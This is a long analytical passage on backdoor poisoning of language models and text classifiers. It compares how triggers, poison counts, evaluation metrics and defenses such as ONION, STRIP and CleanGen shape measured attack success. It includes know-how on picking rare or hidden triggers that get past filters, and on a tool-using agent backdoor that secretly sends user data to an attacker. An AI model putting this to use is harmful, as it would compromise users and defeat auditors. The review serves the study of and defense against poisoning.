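| DPO | topic | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 |

The researchers conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective for negative bias. But most of that advantage comes from VPI, which trained the model on text written by GPT-4, while the other attacks used only text from Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers suspect this is why VPI did so well. The other topic attacks scored 0.21 to 0.29 and the token attacks 0.17 to 0.22, and plain fine-tuning on a topic matched the better token results. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the composite attack scored 0.18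 to 0.22 and fine-tuning on a topic scored 0.21, so the type of trigger also made little difference there.

These averages combine very different amounts of poison. With 5% of the data poisoned, neither the composite attack nor fine-tuning on a topic moved the model much from its baseline on any of the three topics. With 100% poisoned, the composite attack reached 0.37 on OpenAI, and fine-tuning on the topic reached 0.58, higher than VPI reached on that topic at any poisoning rate. The topic trigger can therefore work very well without GPT-4's help, but only with far more poison than someone tampering with another company's data could hope to insert.

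A training set with no clean examples also doesn't train the model to behave normally on prompts without the trigger. The model might have become negative about everything, in which case it would have no backdoor. The study would not have detected this, because it measured negativity only on triggered prompts and its other test was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The token attacks have a similar problem, because their poisoned prompts contained a trigger word and were also about the target topic. If the clean data held few neutral answers on that topic, the model could have learned to react to "Joe Biden" and ignore the intended trigger. Schram's Italian experiment has the same ambiguity. Testing the model on Biden questions without the trigger word would show whether the topic alone sets off the attack.

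The study compares fixed words with topics, not rare triggers with common ones, since its tokens were everyday words and abbreviations such as "truck", "honestly" and "btw". The token attacks did no better than the topic attacks, even though their test was easier. The trigger word was identical in training and testing, while the test questions on the topic had new wording.

The attempts at positive bias failed with both families. The lowest negativity any attack achieved was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unpoisoned model, which was already polite about all three subjects. A target behaviour close to the model's normal behaviour can therefore hide the effect of the choice of trigger.

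The effects of the two defenses do not follow trigger family either. CROW fine-tunes a suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next. It returned the success rate of fine-tuning on a topic to the baseline but hardly affected that of VPI, although the same topics trigger both attacks. It also lowered the poisoned models' average scores on the multiple-choice test to between 0.29 and 0.40, compared with 0.46 for the original model. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a second model and replaces the suspicious ones. It returned every attack's success rate to roughly the baseline with almost no loss of accuracy. But the second model was the original, unpoisoned Llama-2-7b-chat, and a defender who has that model could use it instead of the suspect one.

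### Why 250 documents were enough

The best-known recent study of poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained 72 models in all, including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of data.

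The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the backdoor made the model produce gibberish after it. To measure success, the researchers appended the trigger to 300 ordinary text excerpts and calculated how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor. With 250, models of every size learned it, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

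In Anthropic's published results, the smallest model showed the weakest effect, with a rise of about 240 at the end of training, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. If clean data had diluted the poison, the largest model should have shown the weakest effect. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data.

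They found the same in two smaller experiments. In one, they continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, teaching it to switch from English to German at the trigger. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% led to similar success once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained the trigger. Adding more harmless instruction data made almost no difference.

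The choice of trigger probably matters a great deal here, because only clean documents that contain the trigger lower its poisoned share, s. If a training set has N clean documents and a fraction f of them contain the trigger, the number of poisoned documents that the attacker needs for a given share is

n_p = f·N·s / (1 − s)

If f is greater than zero, the number of poisoned documents must grow in proportion to the training set. If f is zero, s is always 1 and N has no effect. The attacker then needs only enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the association, which took somewhere between 100 and 250 in these experiments. "SUDO" in angle brackets can hardly be common in ordinary web text, so f was presumably close to zero, and under the formula the number of poisoned documents needed should be constant.

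The prediction is different for a phrase that people use. If an average document has 1,000 tokens and the phrase appears in one document out of 100,000, the clean training data would contain it in about 120 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and about 2,600 for the 13-billion-parameter model. With 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned share of documents containing the phrase would be 0.68 for the small model and 0.09 for the large one. An attacker would need about 5,400 poisoned documents to reach 0.68 in the large model.

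Far fewer than 5,400 poisoned documents could be enough if they used the phrase in an unusual context, like the questions that begin with Julia Child's name. The pretraining runs can't show how much this would help, because all 72 models had the same trigger. A second series of runs, with a phrase of known frequency as the trigger, would show the size of the effect.

The fine-tuning experiment doesn't fill this gap. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. To increase the amount of clean data, they added only harmless instructions, which presumably contained neither a harmful request nor the trigger and so provided no evidence against a connection between the two.

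A model can evidently lose a backdoor through further training on clean data without the trigger, even if nothing in that data contradicts the backdoor. After the Pythia model had learned to switch languages, they trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and attack success slowly fell. In the runs from scratch, the poisoned documents were spread over the whole of training, so the model kept receiving new ones and had less time to lose the backdoor.

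Anthropic also notes that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the same number of documents would suffice for larger models or for more complex aims, such as bypassing safety training.

### When the poisoned share matters instead

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its main attack has no trigger. The attack fine-tunes a model on concise, ordinary-looking answers that make it favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, whatever the prompt. To measure success, the researchers gave the model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target.

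Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples about Catholicism. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, because the poisoned share was 40% in both. The researchers contrast this result with the 250-document study.

The contrast largely disappears once we consider which clean examples contradict the poison. An attack meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere has no trigger to set its examples apart, so every clean answer trains the model back towards its normal behaviour. In the formula, f is 1 and s is the poisoned percentage of the dataset, which was 0.4 in both mixtures. For "SUDO" in angle brackets, f is close to zero, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. For a name like "James Bond", f is between these extremes and probably much closer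 to zero, but in a training set of hundreds of billions of tokens, even a tiny f amounts to many documents.

This explanation is plausible, but these two studies alone can't confirm it, because they also differ in the stage of training, the target behaviour and the strength of each poisoned example. A document that ends in several hundred tokens of gibberish teaches the model much more than a short answer with a faint slant. Draganov and colleagues found that the kind of prompt also mattered a lot. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts made the model name Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. Since the two sets were the same size, neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples is enough to predict success. Draganov and colleagues also built versions of the attack that need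 a password. If the explanation based on clean occurrences is right, the success of those versions should depend less on the poisoned percentage, provided the password is rare.

### Testing only the exact string

Most tests with a token trigger use the same string in training and testing. This shows that the backdoor exists, but not what else activates it. A model trained with the trigger "Julia Child" may also react to "Mrs Child" and "the author of Mastering the Art of French Cooking", or it may react only to the exact string "Julia Child". A test that uses only that string gives the same score either way.

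How much the choice of trigger matters depends on who types it. An attacker who uses it as a password will type it correctly, so the exact string is the right test. But an attacker may instead want to influence ordinary people who ask about Julia Child, and they will refer to her in different ways. Suppose the attack succeeds on 94% of questions that use her full name but only 10% of the others, and that 60% of the people asking about her use her full name. The real success rate is then 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 60%. If the attack works equally well however people refer to her, the rate is 94%.

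In their language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also tested triggers that looked similar to the real one and recorded how often the model behaved normally. They call this near-trigger accuracy and treat a high value as good for the attacker, because it means the backdoor is precise. It stayed high in their models. That precision is an advantage if the trigger serves as a password, but if strangers are supposed to type it, a misspelling would keep the backdoor from activating. However, their near-triggers were variants of an artificial trigger, and a model might well treat variants of a famous name as the same thing, since they all appeared in its pretraining data.

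Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how well a backdoor survives rewording. For each of 512 test prompts, they produced 100 new versions of the prompt-specific trigger. Between 40% and 60% of these worked, compared with 10% to 20% for the informal style trigger. The 60% figure is misleading because only about a tenth of the versions at that setting were unique. When nearly all of them were unique, 41% to 46% worked. This is well below what one would expect from a model that had learned to respond to a general meaning, but a defender who blocked one version would still leave many others that work.

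In one printed example, the researchers changed the trigger's wording by hand. The backdoor still fired with other nouns that suited the prompt, but the model gave a harmless answer when the noun was unrelated to the prompt. The model had apparently learned something about how the wording relates to the prompt. They say that fixed triggers also tolerate small changes to some extent, but less consistently.

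### When raw success is inflated

A raw attack success rate is inflated if the attack would have scored lower with a trigger that occurs in ordinary use. A trigger's odd appearance doesn't seem to inflate the rate by itself. Company names worked as triggers for Kurita and colleagues, and in tests of an attack called SteganoBackdoor, raw success barely varied with the frequency of the trigger phrase. The fixed sentence that worked so well in preference poisoning was also plain English.

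A fixed trigger is most likely to inflate measured attack success when little of the data is poisoned and a realistic trigger would vary. At a poisoning rate of 1%, replacing a fixed sentence with varying wording lowered attack success by 21 points according to one judge and 25 according to the other. The drop was mostly smaller when several percent of the data was poisoned, and there may be no visible drop in a simple classifier where attack success is already close to 100%. A study that poisons 5% or 10% of its data is therefore poorly suited to detecting the trigger's effect, and if it finds none, that is weak evidence about an attacker who can add only a few dozen examples.

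The choice of trigger may affect the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs more than it affects the success rate. An attacker who wants a trigger that works like a password can roughly rely on the figure of 250 documents for a simple behaviour in a model of up to 13 billion parameters. That figure is less useful if the model is meant to misbehave whenever people mention a well-known company, because the number of clean mentions grows with the training set.

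Testing only fixed-word triggers can underestimate how well attacks triggered by a topic work. With 5% of the data poisoned, VPI raised Llama 2's average negativity to 0.48, while the highest average from any fixed-word attack was 0.22. Much of this difference is probably due to the quality of the poisoned text, which GPT-4 wrote, but a real attacker can also use a strong model to write it.

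## Do natural triggers bring measurement errors of their own?

Inserting "cf" into a question leaves the rest unchanged, but many natural triggers change the rest too. Suppose the prankster's trigger is a question written in rhyme. To measure attack success, the researcher has to rewrite 200 cooking questions in rhyme, which will slightly change the meaning of some. A clean model may also answer a playful question with a cat joke, which the attack success rate (ASR) counts as a success although no backdoor produced it.

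Natural triggers are also easier to type by accident. When the trigger is an ordinary sentence, people often write part of it, or something close to it, without knowing that it is a trigger. This rarely happens with a trigger like "cf".

### High scores without a backdoor

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022; not the group behind the 2021 study of trigger frequency) measured how often rewriting alone produces the attacker's label. They trained each classifier twice, once on clean data and once on partly poisoned data, and gave both versions the same triggered texts. They tested two attacks that Qi and colleagues published in 2021. One rewrites a text in the style of poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics, and the other gives it a particular sentence structure. For comparison, they tested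 an attack that inserts odd words.

The table shows their results for BERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Trigger | ASR on clean model | ASR on poisoned model | Difference in points | Share of remaining sentences flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted odd word | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 | 98% |
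| Bible style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 | 74% |
| Poetry style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 | 68% |
| Shakespeare style | 85.0% | 91.2% | 6.2 | 41% |

The 8.9% for the odd word is roughly the rate at which such a classifier misclassifies untouched sentences, so inserting the word had almost no effect by itself. Style rewriting, however, produced the attacker's label on 79% to 91% of texts in unpoisoned models, and on 90% to 98% in poisoned ones, across 36 combinations of dataset, style and model.

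Shen, Jiang and colleagues call an attack significantly overestimated if

ASR on clean model / ASR on poisoned model > 1/4

Every style attack far exceeds this limit. The sentence-structure attack exceeds it on SST-2, with a ratio of 0.51 for an LSTM and 0.26 for BERT, but its ratio is only 0.04 to 0.06 on news stories and offensive tweets. On the tweets, BERT's baseline was 3.8% for sentence structure and 8.2% for the odd words, so the natural trigger was the cleaner test there. The paper's general conclusion that inconspicuous attacks succeed mostly because of something other than the trigger is therefore right about its style attacks but not about sentence structure.

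### Subtracting the baseline

As a correction, Shen, Jiang and colleagues propose the attack success rate difference (ASRD), which is the net attack success:

ASRD = |ASR of poisoned model − ASR of clean model|

The poisoned and clean models must classify the same triggered texts. Suppose the poisoned model gives the attacker's label to 180 of 200 rewritten reviews, an ASR of 90%, and the clean model gives it to 160, a baseline of 80%. The backdoor accounts for the difference of 20 reviews, or 10 percentage points.

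Taking the absolute value in the formula is a small flaw, because a poisoned model that gave the attacker's label less often than the clean model would also get a positive score. Plain subtraction is safer.

A more serious limitation is that a high baseline leaves little to measure. If the clean model already gives the attacker's label to 80% of the texts, net success can't exceed 20 points, even for a backdoor that never fails. One can allow for this by dividing by the room that is left:

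(ASR − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

In the example, the backdoor flipped half of the 40 reviews that the clean model had judged correctly. (This assumes that the poisoned model also gives the attacker's label to all 160 of the others.)

The two calculations can give different impressions. The Bible style has a net success of only 14.7 points on SST-2, but it flipped about 74% of the sentences that were left to flip. BERT seems to have learned a backdoor, but the test left little room to measure it. On a set of hate-speech posts, the four styles added 0.2 to 1.5 points with BERT, which is at most 13% of the remaining posts. A difference that small could come from chance variation between two training runs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues left this dataset out of their defense experiments because they did not consider the result a backdoor.

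Subtracting the baseline also changes the comparison between odd and natural triggers. On SST-2, the Bible style is 5 points behind an inserted odd word in raw ASR but 76 points behind in net success. A researcher who replaced "cf" with a writing style and reported only raw ASR would wrongly conclude that the change had barely weakened the attack.

### Why rewriting changes the answer

Shen, Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for the high baselines. Some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data, so a clean model may misclassify them. A perplexity check put 21.1% of the poetry-style SST-2 sentences in this group. Other rewrites changed the meaning of the text so that the attacker's label became correct. One of them reads "this is the great work of polanski", which a model is right to label positive. The researchers searched for such cases automatically and then read the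 candidates, but they give examples without a count.

These reasons probably don't explain the whole baseline. If rewriting only confused the model, it would pick the attacker's label about half the time when there are two labels, and about a quarter of the time on the news dataset, which has four. Yet the baselines on the news dataset were 80% to 87%. Something must have pushed the model towards the attacker's topic, and it is hard to see why a biblical or Shakespearean tone would do that. Rewriting the sentence structure of news stories gave a baseline of only 5% to 6%. A fault in the style rewriting or in the test set might be responsible, so it would be unwise to treat 80% as the normal baseline for a style trigger.

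Semantic similarity scores are not much help in predicting the baseline, so they can't replace a test on a clean model. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) uses such a score to compare triggered texts with their originals. Texts with a rewritten sentence structure scored 0.70 on news stories, 0.72 on SST-2 and 0.65 on offensive tweets. The paper's own attack, which generates a different trigger for each text, scored between 0.79 and 0.87, so rewriting evidently changes the meaning more. But the tweets, which had the lowest similarity, also had the lowest BERT baseline in the 2022 experiments, while SST-2 had the highest similarity and the highest baseline. Perhaps a rewrite easily loses the fine shades of tone that a verdict on a film depends on, but leaves an insult recognizable.

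Natural wording does not raise the baseline by itself. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) inserted a neutral sentence about going to the cinema into film reviews. A clean BERT model gave the attacker's label to 6.2% of them, about its normal error rate. The baseline is less predictable when the inserted phrase expresses an opinion, because it then depends on which label the attacker wants.

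All these classifiers are from 2021 and 2022, and a current chat model would probably classify a film review rewritten in biblical style more accurately than BERT did. But even when the inputs aren't rewritten, a model without a backdoor can show the target behavior in some of its open-ended answers, as in Yan and colleagues' test on abortion.

### Backdoors that fire on part of a trigger

The false activation rate, or how often a backdoor fires without its intended trigger, depends heavily on which inputs the researcher tests. Random text may contain nothing that resembles the trigger, even though the backdoor's victims may often write phrases close to it.

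Yang and colleagues designed the false triggered rate to measure how often text that resembles a trigger activates the backdoor. They add one such piece of text to every test text that doesn't already have the attacker's label, and count how often the model gives that label. To get the rate for a whole trigger, they average over the parts of it that people might plausibly write. In practice, they chose five parts per trigger sentence.

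They used the 2019 trigger by Dai and colleagues, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", on a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews.

| Text added to the review | Attacker's label from clean model | Attacker's label from backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
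| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the full sentence, and a film reviewer could easily write either one. The cinema fragment is the longest of the three but worked least well, so the number of matching words doesn't determine the result. All three begin with "I have watched this movie", but that opening can't be enough to activate the backdoor reliably, or the cinema fragment would have worked better.

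Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight each word gets when the model assigns a label. The backdoored model put nearly all the weight on the inserted sentence and still gave a fragment of it a large share. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough trigger words are present, although the weak result for the cinema fragment implies that some words matter more than others.

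The average false triggered rate for sentence triggers was between 55% and 72% on three sets of product, business and film reviews, 88% on a set of tweets and 99% on a set of online comments. Further training on clean data did not solve the problem. When the researchers planted a backdoor with Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned the model on clean IMDB reviews, the full trigger still worked 96% of the time and its fragments 72%.

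They also tested a variant trained to react only when three chosen words appeared together. Its false triggered rate was 4% to 10%, and its ASR was at least 95% on all five datasets. These low rates should also be compared with the clean model's. On IMDB, the variant's rate was 8.4%, but the clean model gave the attacker's label to 6% or 7% of reviews with similar insertions, so the backdoor accounts for only about two points.

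The researchers put the fragment into every review because a test set may contain few natural examples of it. A false triggered rate is therefore the share of reviews containing the fragment that get the attacker's label, not the share of all reviews that activate the backdoor. To estimate real activations, multiply the rate by the fragment's frequency. If one review in 10,000 mentioned watching the film with friends in those words, a million reviews would contain 100 such mentions, and about 94 would get the attacker's label. A clean model would have given roughly seven of those the same label.

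Yang and colleagues report no false triggered rate for attacks with a single rare word, because a single word contains no shorter sequence of words. A study that uses only triggers like "cf" therefore can't reveal false triggering. This is a practical problem for an attacker, because reviewers may well start asking why a site filed their praise under complaints.

### False activation in an assistant that uses tools

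*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) measured false activation in much newer models. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a specialised assistant, such as one for livestreamers or for people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. The assistant can look up stored information about the user and search the web. When a question contains the trigger, the backdoored model retrieves the user's details and sends them to the attacker's server.

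The trigger is a set of one to five terms from the specialist field, all of which must appear somewhere in the question. One example combines "OBS" (livestreaming software) with "Twitch". Zhang and Pei call these triggers semantic, but they depend on particular words, so they are closer to a token trigger made of several ordinary words.

The clean-model baseline is hardly a concern here, because an attack counts as successful only if the model contacts the attacker's server, and a clean model would have no reason to do so. False activation still matters, and the researchers measured it on 5,000 general questions and instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with the rates converted to activations per million queries.

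| Words in the trigger | ASR for livestreaming triggers | False activation rate | False activations per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 2 | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 97.2% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Longer triggers were better for the attacker in both respects, and adding a second word produced most of the reduction in false activations. Two larger models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The lowest rates are not very precise, because 0.1% of 5,000 queries is only five, a count compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 0.23%.

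Even 1,000 activations per million queries is a lot for a popular assistant. If each one added a joke about a cat to the end of an answer, users would soon tell each other about it. But Zhang and Pei point out that their backdoor leaves almost no sign in the answer that the user reads. An inspector would have to check the record of the model's tool calls, and the number of queries needed depends on the false activation rate. At 1.2%, an inspector who tries about 250 unrelated queries has a 95% chance of seeing at least one activation. At 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000 queries, which is still a modest number for an automated check. A low false activation rate therefore protects this backdoor from its users much better than from an auditor who knows to check the tool calls.

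The figures also depend on the use of general queries. Few of Alpaca's questions would mention livestreaming software, but the assistant's intended users mention it often. Suppose the trigger needs "OBS", "Twitch" and a third term, and 20% of real questions contain only the first two. If the backdoor fired on 5% of those, they would add 10,000 false activations per million queries, five times the table's total for three words. The 5% is invented, and measuring the real rate would require a separate test on questions that contain only some of the trigger words.

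When the trigger is a single word, some of the Alpaca queries that activated the backdoor may have happened to contain it. In those cases the backdoor worked as designed, but for a user the attacker did not have in mind. Whether to count these as false activations depends on whether one is judging the trigger's precision or the chance of discovery. The reason the backdoor fired does not matter for discovery.

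### When only part of the meaning is present

Part of a semantic trigger's meaning can be missing, even though the trigger has no fixed words to cut into fragments. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this in two open image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. (This is a different group from the one behind *BadNL*.) Their trigger is a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. When a prompt describes that scene in any wording, the generator instead draws something the attacker has chosen. The backdoor fired on all 100 new descriptions.

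In its first form, the backdoor also fired on incomplete descriptions 77.8% of the time in Stable Diffusion and 80.9% of the time in SDXL. The researchers added a correction that penalises the model for reacting to fragments of the description. At the strength they chose, this false triggered rate fell to 3.0% in Stable Diffusion and 5.7% in SDXL, while the attack still succeeded every time. At nearly twice that strength, SDXL's attack success dropped to 72.6% and its false triggered rate rose to 10.3%.

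The 3.0% and 5.7% come from tests on fragments like those the researchers had used for the correction. Results were less favourable when they tested the corrected models on newly written prompts, each with some part of the scene missing or changed.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
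| Place missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model's backdoor activated on more than a third of prompts that left out the cat. A researcher who tested only unrelated prompts would have missed this and reported no false activations.

These percentages come from an image generator and are not estimates for chat models. Chen, Jiang and colleagues planted the backdoor by editing the parts of the generator that connect the prompt to the picture, using no poisoned examples. A language model that learns from a mixture of poisoned and clean examples may draw the boundary around a topic quite differently, especially if the clean data includes neighbouring topics. The experiment is still a reason to test language models on prompts that contain most of a trigger's meaning, because a backdoor can be inactive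 on unrelated text yet activate on many of the prompts users are likely to write.

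## Which defenses look stronger than they are when the trigger is conspicuous?

Many defenses look for the trigger in the training data, in users' inputs or in the finished model. Each relies on a trace such as an improbable word, a prediction that seems to stay the same however the input is changed, a token with unusual influence, or a string that the model has memorised. A string like "cf" can leave all of these traces. A name usually leaves fewer and a topic may leave hardly any, so a defense that works well against "cf" could do little against names or topics. The experiments partly support this, but some ordinary phrases were also easy to filter out.

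### Deleting one word at a time

ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for words that make a text less probable. It measures the text's perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model, then deletes one word and measures again. The score of word i is

f_i = p_0 − p_i

where p_0 is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i is the perplexity without that word. If the score exceeds a threshold, ONION removes the word before the text reaches the model.

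A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal. If each of the ten words in "How long should I simmer the stock for onion soup?" has a surprisal of 3, the question's perplexity is e³, or about 20. The table shows what happens when someone adds a trigger. All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Surprisal | Perplexity | Perplexity after deletion | Score |
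|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... simmer cf the stock ..." | 45 over 11 words | 60 | 20 without "cf" | +40 |
| "How long does Julia Child simmer the stock ..." | 35 over 11 words | 24 | 40 without "Julia" | −16 |
| "... simmer Julia Child the stock ..." | 45 over 12 words | 43 | 55 without "Julia" | −12 |

In the first row, "cf" is very improbable and makes the next word less probable, so deleting it makes the text much more probable. In the second, "Child" is easy to predict after "Julia" but surprising alone, so deleting half the name makes the text less probable. The same happens in the third row, although a reader would find that question as odd as the one with "cf". ONION needs a single improbable word whose removal makes the text more probable, and many conspicuous triggers contain no such word.

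Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested ONION on four kinds of trigger. They poisoned 20% of the Alpaca data to make models either abuse the user or refuse to answer. GPT-4o judged the responses to 218 test instructions. The table gives attack success rates before and after ONION.

| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, abuse | Llama 2 7B, refusal | Qwen3-8B, abuse | Qwen3-8B, refusal |
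|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 83.5% → 29.4% | 87.6% → 45.0% | 48.6% → 33.5% | 42.2% → 60.6% |
| "I watched this 3D movie." | 96.3% → 80.6% | 86.7% → 85.8% | 82.1% → 77.7% | 85.8% → 93.6% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% → 86.6% | 87.2% → 88.5% | 87.6% → 83.4% | 88.5% → 85.8% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% → 53.7% | 87.0% → 82.6% | 60.6% → 31.8% | 35.8% → 55.0% |

On Llama 2, the ONION filter lowered the success rate of the trigger "cf" by 54 and 43 points, but lowered that of the other triggers by at most 30 points. Someone who tested only "cf" on this model would have greatly overestimated how well the filter works.

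The pattern doesn't hold on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. There ONION worked best against the style trigger when the target behaviour was abuse, and it increased refusals for three of the four triggers. Perhaps the deletions made some instructions unintelligible, and the model refused for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Giving the same filtered instructions to a clean model would show how often this happens. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, is another exception, where ONION reduced abuse triggered by the fixed sentence from 95.9% to 22.0%.

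### Stable predictions and influential words

STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, mixes a suspicious text with pieces of other texts and checks whether the prediction changes. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, used a version for text classifiers that joins each text to ten different 20-token passages and averages the predicted probabilities. It then computes the entropy of this average:

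H = −Σ p_c·ln(p_c)

Here p_c is the average probability of label c. The entropy is about 0.06 if the average is 99% positive and 1% negative, and about 0.50 if the added passages lower the average to 80% positive. STRIP flags texts with unusually low entropy because a trigger may be keeping the label from changing when passages are added.

STRIP therefore responds to a feature that outweighs everything else in the text, whether or not the feature looks odd. "cf" is well suited to dominating a text because it has no clean occurrences to weaken its connection with the label. But a name can also dominate if the backdoor is strong enough, and an enthusiastic film review may stay positive whatever one adds to it.

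Word attribution looks for the same influence in individual words. One such method, IMBERT, calculates how sensitive the model's loss is to each token's embedding, then masks or deletes the most influential tokens. Other methods use attention. Kim and Lee found that the average attention weight on "cf" was 0.37 in a poisoned Llama 2 and 0.48 in a poisoned Qwen3-8B, which is high for one token in a whole instruction. They don't report this figure for their other triggers. Yang and colleagues observed that a fixed sentence can also attract most of the attention, but a topic or style is spread over many words, none of which has to stand out.

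### Five filters against ordinary phrases

Xue and colleagues tested how well a combination of filters works when the trigger is an ordinary phrase. They trained classifiers on film-review sentences (SST-2) or on tweets labelled offensive or inoffensive (OLID), with 50 poisoned examples in each training set. Their main comparison used 20 triggers, all real phrases.

They then ran five filters over the poisoned examples. Three were ONION, STRIP and a version of IMBERT that averages the influence of all tokens in a text. A fourth flagged texts with unusually stable predictions, and the fifth reworded each text up to three times and flagged it if its label changed too often. The researchers removed every poisoned example that any filter flagged, trained a new model on the remaining data and measured success after defense. The table shows results for six of the phrases, all of which appeared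 openly in the poisoned examples.

| Trigger | Model and task | Raw ASR | Success after defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom and Jerry" | Llama-3.2-1B, reviews | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| "needs more experiments" | Qwen3-14B, tweets | over 99% | 9.5% |
| "James Bond" | RoBERTa, reviews | 97.3% | 14.6% |
| "Patek Philippe" | RoBERTa, tweets | over 99% | 40.3% |
| "dear reviewers" | BERT, tweets | over 99% | 40.3% |
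| "Michael Jackson" | BERT, reviews | 94.3% | 42.1% |

After defense, the attack still succeeded 47.7% of the time when the trigger was "Shaun the Sheep", but never when it was the rarer name "Bishop Sycamore". Filters can evidently look good against some natural phrases as well as against odd tokens.

However, the test favoured the filters. They had access to a model identical to the one under attack, and false alarms didn't count against them, because the researchers removed only the flagged examples that really were poisoned. Four of the five filters used thresholds that about 5% of clean examples would also cross. In SST-2, which has 67,349 training sentences, each of these filters would flag roughly 3,400 clean sentences. Together, the four would flag between 3,400 and 13,500 clean sentences, depending on how much they overlap, to find at most 50 poisoned ones. A developer with plenty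 of data might accept that loss.

The same study provides the most direct evidence that rarity helps the filters. Xue and colleagues ranked the phrases by Zipf frequency, a logarithmic measure of how often words occur in general English. Attack success before defense barely varied, but success after defense and the number of poisoned examples that passed the filters both fell sharply for the rarer phrases. If the trend continued, the filters would look even better against "cf", but the frequency analysis included no nonsense strings. The researchers also paired different phrases with different models and tasks, which could account for part of the trend.

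The filters seem to depend on the trigger phrase appearing in the poisoned examples. Xue and colleagues' attack leaves it out. With "James Bond" as the trigger and 50 poisoned examples, it succeeded 88.1% of the time after defense, compared with 14.6% when the phrase was visible. The trigger's rarity also made little difference to this attack. Good results against visible triggers, whether odd or ordinary, therefore don't carry over to attackers who can hide them.

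The paper also compared triggers at a fixed raw ASR of 99%, letting the amount of poison vary. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the odd combination "sunrise marble whisper" still succeeded 29.9% of the time after defense, while a trigger based on machine paraphrasing succeeded 60.2% of the time. We would expect this order if the filters depend on recognisable words. But part of the 60.2% may come from errors that a clean model would also make on the paraphrased reviews, as with other rewritten texts.

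The meaning of a natural phrase can also affect how strong a defense looks. When Xue and colleagues changed the target label for "dear reviewers" from offensive to inoffensive, the attack success rate without a defense dropped from over 99% to 58.3%, while the rate with a defense barely changed, from 40.3% to 39.6%. The filters therefore appear to remove about 59 points of success in the first case and only 19 in the second, even though the attack succeeds about equally often after filtering. Results for names were less sensitive to the label. A nonsense string should avoid this problem because it has no meaning that could suit one label better than another.

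Some of the attack's remaining success may be ordinary misclassification. An unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label to 5.3% of the reviews with "James Bond", and subtracting that rate leaves a net success after defense of about 9 percentage points. The results for tweets would need a similar correction, especially when the target label is inoffensive, since even an unpoisoned classifier may often miss offensive tweets.

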